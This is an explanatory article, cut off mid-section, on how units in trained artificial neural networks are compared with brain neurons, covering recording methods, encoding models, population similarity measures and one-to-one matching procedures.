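# Correspondences between units in artificial neural networks and neurons in the brain

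## Units, neurons and three meanings of correspondence

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple elements that pass numbers to one another. Its inventors took the idea and the name from the nervous system. After a network is trained on a task such as recognising objects in photographs, some of its elements respond to stimuli much as particular brain cells do. For example, a network that sorts photographs usually has elements near its input that each respond to edges at a particular angle, and so do cells in the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes sight. Neuroscientists study such resemblances because they want working models of the brain. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, are interested because a match with a brain cell might help them work out what an element of a network stands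 for.

A *unit* is one element of an artificial network and outputs a single number for each input. A *neuron* is a nerve cell. The literature often calls both "neurons", which can cause confusion.

### What a unit computes and what a neuron does

A unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function f, the nonlinearity:

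y = f(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A common choice for f, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. Inputs of 1 and 0.5 give a sum of 1, so the output is 1. Inputs of 0.2 and 1 give −1.1, so the output is 0. The output grows as the inputs come to resemble the pattern of the weights. Units are arranged in layers, each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, and training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives the right answers. Without a nonlinear f, each output of the network would be a single weighted sum of the original inputs, however many layers there were.

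A neuron receives molecules called neurotransmitters from other neurons at contact points called synapses, many of which are on its branching arms, the dendrites. Some inputs make the cell more likely to fire and others make it less likely. When the combined input is excitatory enough, the cell fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike runs down a long fibre, the axon, and triggers the release of neurotransmitter onto the next cells. Spikes are much alike, so a stronger response often means more spikes in a given time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* describes a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires more the further the animal's body stretches.

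Researchers usually compare a unit's output with this firing rate. The comparison leaves out the exact timing of spikes and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that spread across brain regions and change their behaviour over seconds to minutes. Standard networks have no obvious counterpart to neuromodulators.

### What the recordings measure

Nobody can yet read every neuron in a mammal's brain, and the methods for reading some of them do not measure the same quantity.

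Electrodes measure spikes most directly. A thin probe in the tissue samples the voltage 20,000 times a second or more, and software uses the shape of each spike to assign it to a cell, though it sometimes misses a spike or assigns it to the wrong cell. Calcium imaging is less direct. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so experimenters give the cells a protein that glows when it binds calcium and film them through a microscope, typically at 1 to 30 frames a second. With this method they can record tens of thousands of cells, target one genetic type and return to the same cells days later. But the glow lasts longer than the spike, and a rapid burst may produce a signal ten times larger than the same number of spikes spread out.

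The recording method affects how responsive and selective neurons appear. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, compared 11,030 neurons recorded with electrodes and 41,578 recorded with calcium imaging, in the same areas of mouse visual cortex and with the same gratings, photographs and films. Both methods gave similar results for what neurons prefer, such as which angle of grating or which speed of flicker. But a larger share of neurons responded in the electrode recordings, and the responsive neurons were more selective in the imaging data. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology*, also found that the method changed what a decoder could extract from a whole population. A highly selective unit may therefore look more brain-like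 when compared with imaging data than with electrode data.

Functional MRI, the usual method in people, cannot resolve single cells. Active neurons release substances that widen nearby blood vessels, and the fresh blood normally brings more oxygen than the cells use. The scanner detects this rise in oxygen, which takes seconds to develop. The smallest volume it measures, the voxel, is often about a cubic millimetre. *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance* estimates that a voxel holds one to two million neurons and other cells. A unit that predicts a voxel well therefore matches the combined activity of many neurons. A voxel looks selective only where many neurons with the same preference sit together. For that reason, *Functional MRI of Auditory Responses in the Zebra Finch Forebrain*, a study of songbirds, warns against using the method to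 draw conclusions about the selectivity of individual neurons.

### The terms of a comparison

*Tuning* is the pattern of a unit's or neuron's responses across a set of stimuli. Take a neuron that fires 8, 2, 1 and 1 spikes to bars at four angles, and a unit that outputs 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The scales differ but the pattern is identical, so the two have the same tuning. One common summary of how sharp a tuning is, and the main one that Siegle and colleagues used, is lifetime sparseness. For responses r₁ to r_N to N stimuli it is usually computed as

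S = (1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)) / (1 − 1/N)

which equals 0 when every stimulus gives the same response and 1 when only a single stimulus gives any. The neuron above has a mean of 3 and a mean square of 17.5, so S is about 0.65.

The *native axes* of a system are the coordinate axes defined by its individual units or neurons. In a network with two units, a photograph that produces outputs of 3 and 1 is the point (3, 1) on a plane. Rotating the axes preserves every distance between points but makes each new axis a mixture of units, so the geometry alone does not favor the native axes. However, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a nonlinearity breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. This may encourage a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "contains a dog's snout", to line up with a unit, but does not guarantee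 it.

A *polysemantic unit* responds to several seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neuroscientists call the same property in a neuron *mixed selectivity*. One hypothesis about why such units exist is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading the features over shared units. In the smallest example from Elhage and colleagues, a network stores five features in two dimensions by pointing them at the corners of a pentagon. Each feature interferes slightly with its neighbours, but this does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

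Two more terms concern how a match is scored. *Held-out data* are stimuli that a researcher keeps back while fitting a model or choosing a match. If someone picks the best of 10,000 units using 50 photographs, some unit will fit well by luck, and only testing on new photographs can reveal this. The second term, the *noise ceiling*, is needed because a neuron's response to the same picture varies. It may fire nine spikes the first time and eleven the next. The noise ceiling is the best score a perfect model could reach despite this variation. If the variation makes up 40 per cent of the variance in a neuron's responses, no model of the stimulus can explain more than 60 per cent, and a model that explains 45 per cent has reached three quarters of the ceiling. Measured against this ceiling, some networks do very well. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports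 that the features of speech-recognition networks account for nearly all the explainable variance at some recording sites in squirrel monkeys.

### One neuron as a deep network

The formula for a unit began as a simplified model of a neuron. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described brain cells as on-off logic devices, and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 added weights that a machine could learn. One way to judge how closely a unit resembles a neuron is to ask how large an artificial network is needed to reproduce a single neuron, as David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London did in a 2021 paper, reprinted in Beniaguev (2023), *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*.

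They used a detailed simulation of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large output neuron of the cortex. They fed random spikes to synapses all over its dendrites for more than 200 hours of simulated time, then trained networks to predict from those inputs whether the cell would spike in each millisecond. They measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that a network gives a higher spike probability to a millisecond with a spike than to one without. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. As a check, they first tried a much simpler neuron model, the integrate-and-fire cell, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit predicted its spikes with an AUC of 0.997.

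For the detailed cell, networks reached the chosen standard of 0.991 only with five to eight layers. The main example had seven layers of 128 channels each and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. After the NMDA receptors were removed from the simulated synapses, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The current through an NMDA receptor depends on the local voltage, and so on the activity of neighbouring synapses. Inputs on the same branch therefore multiply each other's effect instead of merely adding up.

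The number of layers was reported as an upper bound, and the search covered only two types of network. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the networks' accuracy nearly levels off at four layers. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulated cell with a model that carries slowly fading memories from one moment to the next. It needed about 53,000 adjustable parameters, and a variant that groups neighbouring synapses into branches needed about 8,000, compared with some ten million for the original network. Performance fell sharply, though, when they simplified the way the model combines its inputs. Both architectures support the conclusion that a weighted sum followed by one nonlinearity does not reproduce this cell.

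A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or, which requires a response when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the unit fires when its weighted input exceeds a threshold θ, it needs w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ to respond to either input alone, and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ to stay silent when both are on. It must also stay silent with no input, so θ ≥ 0, and the first two conditions then make w₁ + w₂ greater than θ, which contradicts the third. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) reports that a simulated rat layer 5 cell solves the problem once an algorithm has tuned the strengths and positions of its synapses, and that it also learns to classify images and sounds. Evidence from living animals also suggests that neurons do more than such units. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power* describes a July 2026 experiment in which mice explored a new virtual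 environment, and some dendrites in the hippocampus, a region for memory and navigation, began to represent the new location before the cell body did.

Lynn (2025) presents serious counter-evidence in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*. The study fitted each recorded neuron with exactly the formula for a unit, using a smooth on-off curve as f and the activity of other recorded neurons as inputs. These models accounted for over 90 per cent of a neuron's variability in mouse hippocampus with a median of 214 inputs, 91 per cent in mouse visual cortex with 108, and 62 per cent in the roundworm *C. elegans* with five.

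The results may well be compatible. Beniaguev, Segev and London drove their cell with random input at millisecond resolution, which exercises the full range of what the dendrites can do. Lynn described natural activity in an animal, where a cell may use only part of that range, and did so in coarser time steps (30 milliseconds in the hippocampus). More importantly, Lynn's inputs were the neurons that best predicted the cell, chosen without knowledge of the wiring. Two cells that share a source of input predict each other well even if neither connects to the other. A unit can therefore summarize a neuron's activity well without accurately describing how the neuron produces it.

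### Single neurons or populations

Long before there were trained networks to compare with brains, neuroscientists disagreed about whether to describe the brain in terms of single neurons or groups of them. Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a percept or a thought corresponds to a cell assembly, a group of neurons that excite one another because they have often fired together. A neuron may belong to several assemblies, so its activity alone does little to show which assembly is active. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats, begun in the late 1950s, encouraged the opposite view, because they found cells whose preferred stimulus was easy to describe, such as an edge at a particular angle and place. Horace Barlow generalised this view in 1972, arguing that perception rests on a small number of active neurons, each standing for something specific. Recording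 methods favoured Barlow's view for a long time, since experimenters could record only a few cells at once and tended to pursue the ones with clear tuning. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews later studies in which such cells turned out to be relatively uncommon, while cells with ambiguous tuning carried plenty of information about the task when analysed together. Some cells do have clear tuning, including "concept cells" that respond to one particular object however it looks.

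### Three claims

When someone says that part of a network corresponds to part of a brain, the statement can mean at least three things.

Correspondence can mean that a unit and a neuron have *the same tuning*. Researchers can test this by showing both the same stimuli, ideally held-out ones, and comparing their response patterns. Of the three meanings, this is the closest to Barlow's thinking, and it concerns the native axes, which are the individual units and neurons themselves.

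Correspondence can mean that two populations carry *the same information*. Taken strictly, this standard is too easy to meet, because the raw pixels of a photograph contain at least as much information about it as any neurons responding to it. Researchers therefore test what information can be extracted with a simple function, usually a weighted sum. Suppose one network has a unit for brightness, B, and a unit for contrast, C, while another has two units that output B + C and B − C. Half the sum of the second pair is B and half the difference is C, so weighted sums can recover either network's outputs from the other's. Yet if brightness and contrast vary independently with equal variance, no unit in one network correlates with a unit in the other beyond about 0.71 in magnitude. Barrett and colleagues cite work that found something similar in networks that learned the same task from different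 random starting weights. Their units spanned overlapping spaces even where the individual units differed.

Correspondence can also mean that a unit and a neuron play *the same causal role*, so silencing or driving either one changes what its system does in the same way. Testing this requires intervening on both the unit and the neuron.

Two units can have identical tuning but play different roles in a network. For example, a researcher could copy an edge-detecting unit in a network that classifies photographs, keeping the incoming weights but setting every outgoing weight to zero. The copy would respond to every picture exactly as the original does, so any neuron that matches one would match the other. Deleting the original may damage the network's performance, but deleting the copy cannot, because its output doesn't affect the rest of the network.

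The example is artificial, but ordinary networks show a milder version of the same gap. In experiments that Barrett and colleagues review, researchers deleted units from image classifiers one at a time and compared the loss of accuracy with each unit's selectivity for a class of object. The two were only weakly related. A later analysis looked at the worst-affected class instead of overall accuracy and found a correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a single class, but many others hardly mattered. The same experiment is far harder on single neurons in a living brain, and in 2018 Barrett and colleagues wrote that technical limits still mostly ruled it out.

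## Predicting a neuron from a weighted sum of many units

Most published comparisons between networks and brains are about shared information. Researchers try to predict one neuron's responses from a weighted sum of the outputs of many units. The fitted function is a *population-level mapping*, and together with the network it forms an *encoding model* of the neuron.

### How to fit and score an encoding model

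An experimenter shows an animal some hundreds or thousands of photographs, usually several times each, and records how strongly a neuron responds. The same photographs then go through a trained network, and the experimenter stores the output of every unit in one layer. The model predicts the neuron's response to a photograph as

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where x₁ to xₙ are the outputs of the layer's units. The network stays exactly as training left it. Only the constant b and the weights w come from the recordings.

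There are usually more weights than photographs. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, put the size of a layer at roughly 4,000 to 800,000 units, while the image set they use most has 3,200 images. Some choice of weights will then reproduce every recorded response perfectly, random variation included, and do badly on new photographs. *Ridge regression* deals with this by penalising large weights. It minimises

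Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

where y is the recorded response, the sum Σ runs over the photographs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Because of the penalty, a small weight is poor evidence that a unit's tuning differs from the neuron's. Suppose two units always give identical outputs and the neuron's response equals that output. Weights of 1 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do 500 and −499. Ridge regression gives each unit a weight near one half, because that makes the sum of the squared weights smallest. If a hundred units shared the same output, each would get about a hundredth. The main alternative to ridge regression, *partial least squares*, first builds a few weighted sums of units that vary as closely as possible with the neuron's responses, then predicts the neuron from those sums alone.

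Han and colleagues split the images into five parts, fit the model on four and test it on the fifth, repeating this until they have tested on every part. They choose λ by a similar procedure within the four fitting parts. The model's score is the Pearson correlation r between predicted and actual responses to held-out images. They score every layer this way and keep the best one. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* questions the usual assumption that one layer corresponds to one brain area, since modern networks often have many more layers than the visual system has areas.

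The last step is to correct for noise. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) use recordings in which the animals viewed each image 50 times. They measure a neuron's reliability by correlating its responses in one half of the repeats with those in the other half, and they drop every recording site with a reliability of 0.7 or less. They then divide r by the square root of the product of the neuron's reliability and the model's, which is 1 for a network with no randomness. For such a network, if r is 0.63 and the neuron's reliability is 0.81, the corrected correlation is 0.63/0.9 = 0.7, and squaring it gives 49 per cent of the explainable variance. Dropping unreliable sites makes sense statistically, but it means the published scores describe the neurons that respond most consistently to pictures.

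### How high the scores have risen

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) popularised the method in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They trained a network to categorise objects and used its units to predict the responses of neurons in macaque monkeys, particularly in V4, an intermediate visual area, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late area that is important for recognising objects. A later review, *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence between the Human Brain and Artificial Neural Networks*, reports that the predictions explained roughly half of the variance. Training the network to recognise objects was enough to produce units whose weighted sums followed the neurons' responses, even though the network was never trained on neural data.

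*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) turned the procedure into a public ranking, Brain-Score, which combines the median correlation across the neurons of each area with measures of behaviour and timing. Because the published neural score is based on medians, half of the neurons have correlations below it.

By 2025 the top networks in some of these rankings had little room left to improve. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, report that networks reach about 90 per cent of the agreement between individuals in macaque IT and in human fMRI responses to natural images, and nearly 90 per cent in mouse visual cortex. But in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys, the best networks fall far below the agreement between individuals.

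The ceiling for these percentages is how well one animal's neurons predict another's, rather than how reliable the neurons' responses are. Feather and colleagues treat this as the standard for a model. If the corrected correlation between two monkeys is 0.7 and the network reaches 0.63, the network scores 90 per cent, although more than half of the explainable variance remains unexplained. The standard is sensible because a model of monkeys in general should not have to reproduce one monkey's quirks. But it may be too lenient when recordings are small. An experimenter predicts the second monkey's neurons from perhaps a few hundred neurons in the first, while the network supplies thousands of units, so part of the network's success may come from having more units to predict from.

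Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Only Brains Align with Brains* that the pattern of alignment across several brain regions exposes limits of such models.

### Images that drive a chosen neuron

Held-out photographs are an easy test if they resemble those used to fit the model. A harder test is to make an image for which the model predicts an extreme response and check whether the real neuron responds as predicted. The experimenter starts from some image, calculates how each pixel affects the predicted response, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise that response, and repeats.

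Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo did this for V4 neurons in macaques in 2019. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* describes their first step as a one-to-one map between neurons and elements of the model. In the terms used here it was a population-level mapping, because each neuron was matched to a fitted combination of units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, rather than to a single existing unit. The synthetic images look like textures and resemble no natural object. They raised the neurons' activity by about 40 per cent on average compared with natural images, and the review mentioned above gives the figure as 39 per cent over the highest natural firing rate. The team also tried to excite one neuron while keeping its recorded neighbours quiet, which is harder because nearby cells often share preferences. MIT News reports that for most of the neurons tested, they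 did this with little increase in the neighbours' activity.

However, the model's predictions were only about 54 per cent accurate for the synthetic images, compared with nearly 90 per cent for natural ones. A mapping can therefore find an image that strongly excites a cell without accurately predicting how strongly the cell will respond.

Also in 2019, Walker, Sinz and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice, reported in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. They fitted their network directly to the neural recordings instead of using one trained for object recognition. It had three convolutional layers shared by all the neurons, followed by a separate weighted sum for each neuron. (A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image.) An earlier version, *Inception in visual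 cortex*, reports that the synthesised images drove their target cells significantly better than the comparison images did.

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, experimenters used a model to design varied images that should all excite a given V1 neuron. To test whether any image close to the neuron's single best image would work as well, they also altered that best image in random directions, keeping the results closer to it, pixel by pixel, than any of the designed images were. The randomly altered images produced only 55 per cent of the response that the designed images did. This average difference is large, and closeness in pixels can't explain it. The evidence for single cells is thinner, with about 21 per cent of the neurons showing a significant difference on their own after correction for multiple tests.

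These experiments are the best evidence that encoding models capture something real about neurons. However, they change only the image, not the brain or the network, so they test tuning and information but not whether any unit plays the same causal role as the neuron.

### Comparing whole populations

Fitting one neuron at a time gives a separate score for each neuron, but several other measures compare two whole populations at once. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) define the common ones in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*. In their definitions, X is a table with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit of one system, and Y is the corresponding table for the other system.

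*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares a network with a brain area without matching units to neurons. For every pair of stimuli, it calculates how different the two responses are in the network and, separately, in the brain area. With 100 stimuli, this gives 4,950 dissimilarities for each, and the score is the correlation between the two lists. If a network responds similarly to a dog and a wolf but very differently to a dog and a chair, a brain area with the same pattern of similarities scores well.

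*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), in its linear form, is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

after subtracting each column's mean. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula looks as if it compared units, but the numerator is also equal to the sum of the entries of XXᵀ multiplied by the matching entries of YYᵀ, and those two tables hold the similarity of every stimulus to every other. CKA is therefore close kin to RSA.

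*Procrustes analysis* finds the rotation R, with or without a reflection, that brings XR as close as possible to Y, then scores how well the two match. It is stricter than an unconstrained weighted sum, which can stretch some directions and shrink others.

A system with two units, one that responds to faces and one that responds to cars, illustrates what all of these leave out. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new outputs (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2.

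| Photograph | Face unit | Car unit | Rotated unit A | Rotated unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| Car | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Face and car | 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Empty street | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance between the face and the car is 14.1 before and after. The distance between the face and the picture with both is 10 before and after, and the same holds for every other pair. But the tunings have changed completely. Unit A responds equally to faces and cars, and unit B goes up for cars and down for faces. Neither correlates with an original unit beyond 0.71 in magnitude, the same limit as in the earlier example of brightness and contrast. (A ReLU cannot output −7.1, but adding 10 to every output of unit B changes neither the distances nor the tuning.)

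CKA and Procrustes both give these two systems a perfect score, and so does RSA if it uses Euclidean distance. Many researchers, including Wu and colleagues, instead measure distance as one minus the correlation between the responses to two stimuli. Computing that correlation involves subtracting the mean output across units, which a rotation can change, so this version of RSA is only approximately unaffected by rotation.

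Ridge regression has the same property. Suppose a neuron follows the face unit, so that a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on the other predicts its response. After the rotation, weights of 0.71 on A and −0.71 on B predict it equally well, and the penalty is the same because their squares also add up to 1. In general, rotating the units and rotating the weights to match doesn't change any prediction. It doesn't change any synthesised image either, because the predicted response is the same function of the pixels. So successfully driving a neuron using a ridge-fitted sum is not evidence that the network has a unit like that neuron.

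Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, found a similar gap in trained networks. They trained 20 small convolutional networks to read handwritten digits, each from a different random start. For a second set of 20, they added a term to the training objective that made the response patterns of hidden units preferring the same digit more similar, so that the units specialised in particular digits. Both sets were about 98.5 per cent accurate.

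To measure how the units were organised, they treated each unit as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the stimuli. The units of a network then form a cloud, which may be smooth or fall into clumps. Their measure, based on the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, asks how well the distances within one cloud can line up with those within another. They compared each set of networks with ordinary ones:

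| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialist units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows is statistically significant. The wiring changed along with the organisation, and units preferring the same digit were more strongly connected to one another in the specialist networks. These networks were also slightly less accurate on heavily blurred digits, at 28 per cent against 32.

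Bertram and colleagues produced this gap deliberately, using an easy task and a training term designed for the purpose, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary networks. But it does prove that RSA and CKA scores can be high even when tuning is quite different. They also found that a well-chosen 5 per cent of the neurons recorded in mouse retina or V1 was enough to bring these scores close to their maximum, so the scores do little to constrain the tuning of the other 95 per cent.

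### Predicting the units from the neurons

An encoding model can score perfectly even if most of the network has no counterpart in the brain. Suppose a network represents brightness, contrast and the angle of the light, and a brain area represents only brightness and contrast. Weighted sums of units will predict every neuron, because the regression can give the angle a weight of zero. A researcher would discover that the neurons cannot predict the units for the angle only by running the regression the other way, from neurons to units.

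Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar tested how well network units predict monkeys' neurons, and how well the neurons predict the units, in *Reverse predictivity for bidirectional comparison of neural networks and biological brains* (Nature Machine Intelligence, March 2026). York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the work. The researchers used 1,320 natural or realistic synthetic images of ten objects, including a bear, a face, a car and a chair, against various backgrounds. They added 300 images of the same objects in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons did not predict many of the networks' units as well. The researchers found no such asymmetry between the brains of two monkeys.

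Neurons recorded in one monkey predicted another monkey's neurons better than they predicted the units of a layer. This suggests that the small number of recorded neurons, a few hundred at most, is not the only reason they predict thousands of units poorly. The small sample may still matter, because electrodes in two monkeys tend to sample similar neurons in the same area, while a layer's units may include properties that the brain represents in cells nobody recorded. The brain may also represent some of these properties in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

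The poorly predicted units also seem to matter less for behaviour. An earlier paper, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), found that the units that monkey IT neurons predicted best were better than the worst-predicted units at predicting how well people and monkeys told objects apart, across object categories. Similarly, the neurons that another monkey's neurons predicted best were better predictors of human behaviour. This result is more useful for interpretability than a high forward score because it at least separates the units that share something with the brain from those that may not.

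Kostousov and colleagues tried to reduce the asymmetry through training. They trained a network without labels to give similar outputs to two altered versions of the same picture. A layer's activity varies much more along some directions than others. When the directions are ranked by variance, the variance of the i-th falls roughly as 1/i^α, so a larger α means that fewer directions hold most of the variance. They added a penalty to the training objective that pushed α in one layer towards a chosen value, and used no neural data in training.

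In the networks with the highest α, 168 IT sites could explain 29 per cent of the units' variance, up from 12 per cent. The combined score, 2FR/(F + R), where F is the forward score and R is the reverse score, rose from about 20 to 31 per cent. Kostousov and colleagues call the loss in forward prediction modest, but their rounded numbers imply that the forward score fell from above 40 per cent to about a third.

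The gain could also come from a drop in the layer's dimensionality. A layer whose variance lies along fewer directions is easier to predict from almost any set of neurons or artificial units, and Kostousov and colleagues found that the effective number of dimensions fell as α rose. Predicting the altered units from 168 units of an unrelated network would test this. If that score rose just as much, the training would have made the layer simpler without making it more like IT.

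### When the wrong network predicts well

Researchers often treat a high forward score as support for a particular design, such as the idea that the visual cortex relies on recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into earlier steps. The brain's true design is unknown, so Han and colleagues tested the method on an artificial network whose design they knew. They sampled 3,000 units from each of its layers as if they were neurons and compared how well six candidate networks predicted them. One candidate always had the same design as the network being predicted and, in nearly every case, differed from it only in its random starting weights. The data also had no noise, so conditions were far better than in any brain recording.

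The correct design usually had the highest median score, but a wrong design did for several layers of three of the hidden networks. In one case, the hidden network was ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, and the best match was CORnet-S, which has them. An experimenter who got those results from a brain would have inferred connections that did not exist. In a broader comparison, Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, in which every patch of an image can directly affect how every other patch is processed. The scores of the two groups overlapped heavily in many layers.

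Models are even harder to tell apart by their scores on real brains. Han and colleagues found that scores for the macaque areas V2, V4 and IT had a standard deviation below 0.03 across very different designs. AlexNet predicted the brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet trained from a different starting point. This suggests that the method may be near its limit, because a model of the brain is unlikely to do better than a network predicting a separately trained copy of itself.

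This is probably because the regression is so flexible. Networks trained on the same photographs learn much of the same information, and a free choice of weights can extract it from any of them. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in 35 vision models when they tested how clearly each measure separates models that share a design and training from models that don't. The gap between the average similarities was 3.95 standard deviations for RSA and 3.91 for CKA, but smaller for linear prediction. So RSA and CKA detect differences between designs, even though Bertram and colleagues could reorganise a network's units without changing either score.

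Better images make it easier to tell models apart. Han and colleagues could distinguish model designs more easily with natural photographs than with the textures and noise that Brain-Score used for the early visual areas. In a review summarised in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte recommend the more direct approach of choosing the images on which rival models disagree most. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) alter images along the direction that a model associates with an IT neuron, which reveals differences between models that their prediction scores do not show.

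Another option is to restrict the mapping. Almost any network can pass the comparison if the mapping is very loose, but if it is very strict, such as pairing single units with single neurons, even another animal of the same species may fail. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes finding the kind of mapping that works between animals, then applying it in both directions between network and brain to test whether the network matches the brain as well as another animal's brain would.

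## Matching one unit to one neuron

A weighted sum of units can predict a neuron even when no single unit resembles it. To find out whether any unit does, researchers compare units and neurons in pairs. An experimenter shows both systems the same stimuli and calculates rᵢⱼ, the correlation between the responses of unit i and neuron j, for every combination. The matching procedures all start from this table of correlations and differ in how they pick pairs from it. Two units and two neurons are enough to show the differences:

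| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unit B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

### Best partners and mutual best partners

The loosest procedure, *semi-matching*, pairs each neuron with the unit that correlates with it most. For m neurons, the score is

s = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ rᵢⱼ

In the example, both neurons are matched to unit A, and the score is 0.85. Unit B has no match, but this doesn't lower the score.

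Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four near-copies of AlexNet on the same photographs from different random starting weights, then used semi-matching to find each unit's best partner in another network. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so some units recurred almost exactly and others had no close counterpart. Because correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, they repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's output reveals about the other's, and seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same.

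A stricter rule keeps a pair only if each member is the other's best partner, so rᵢⱼ must be the largest number in both its row and its column. Only unit A and neuron 1 qualify in the example. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to pairs of separately trained language models and pairs of vision models. They call the matched units "Rosetta Neurons". The number of matches grew roughly as the number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a network with ten times as many units would have only three to five times as many matches.

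The rule sets no minimum correlation, so a pair can qualify even if its two members are only weakly correlated. It also excludes very few members of the smaller group when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose an experimenter compares 100 neurons with 10,000 units, and all the correlations are independent random numbers. Each neuron's correlation with its best unit is the highest of 10,000, so it will almost always exceed that unit's correlations with the other 99 neurons. On average, 99 of the 100 neurons will have a mutual best partner by chance.

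Researchers therefore need to measure how many matches chance produces in their own data. Dravid and colleagues shuffled the inputs for one network of each pair, so that each correlation compared responses to different inputs. Between 20 and 100 matches remained, and the number no longer grew steadily with network size. Untrained networks also produced few matches. The shuffled counts are far below what independent random numbers would give, probably because units in the same network vary together and a few of them are the best partner for many units in the other network.

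### One-to-one assignment

*One-to-one assignment* requires every unit to have its own neuron and every neuron its own unit. With N of each, the score is

s = max over π of (1/N) Σᵢ r(i, π(i))

where π is a permutation, a list that gives each unit a different neuron. There are N! permutations, already more than two billion billion for 20 units, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all.

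In the example, the best assignment pairs A with neuron 2 and B with neuron 1, for an average score of 0.8. Keeping the strongest pair, A and neuron 1, would leave B with neuron 2 and lower the average to 0.5. The procedure therefore gives up the only pair that passed the mutual test. Because it maximises the total score, a pair's presence in the result is weak evidence that its two members are each other's closest counterparts.

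One-to-one matching can also force a unit into a poor pair. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent variation among faces while another uses five. Five pairs could fit well, but the sixth unit would end up with an almost unrelated partner. In their comparisons, one-to-one matching usually gave a unit the same partner as simply choosing its best match, especially when that match was strong. Where the two procedures disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse.

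One-to-one assignment makes most sense when every individual has the same cells. *Inferring and Learning from Neuronal Correspondences* (2015) matched neurons across six leeches, and the average activity of the matched cells in five animals predicted the activity in the sixth. Mammals are less uniform. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* cites estimates that the number of neocortical neurons varies by up to a factor of two between people, so a perfect pairing is impossible even between two human brains.

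### Soft matching

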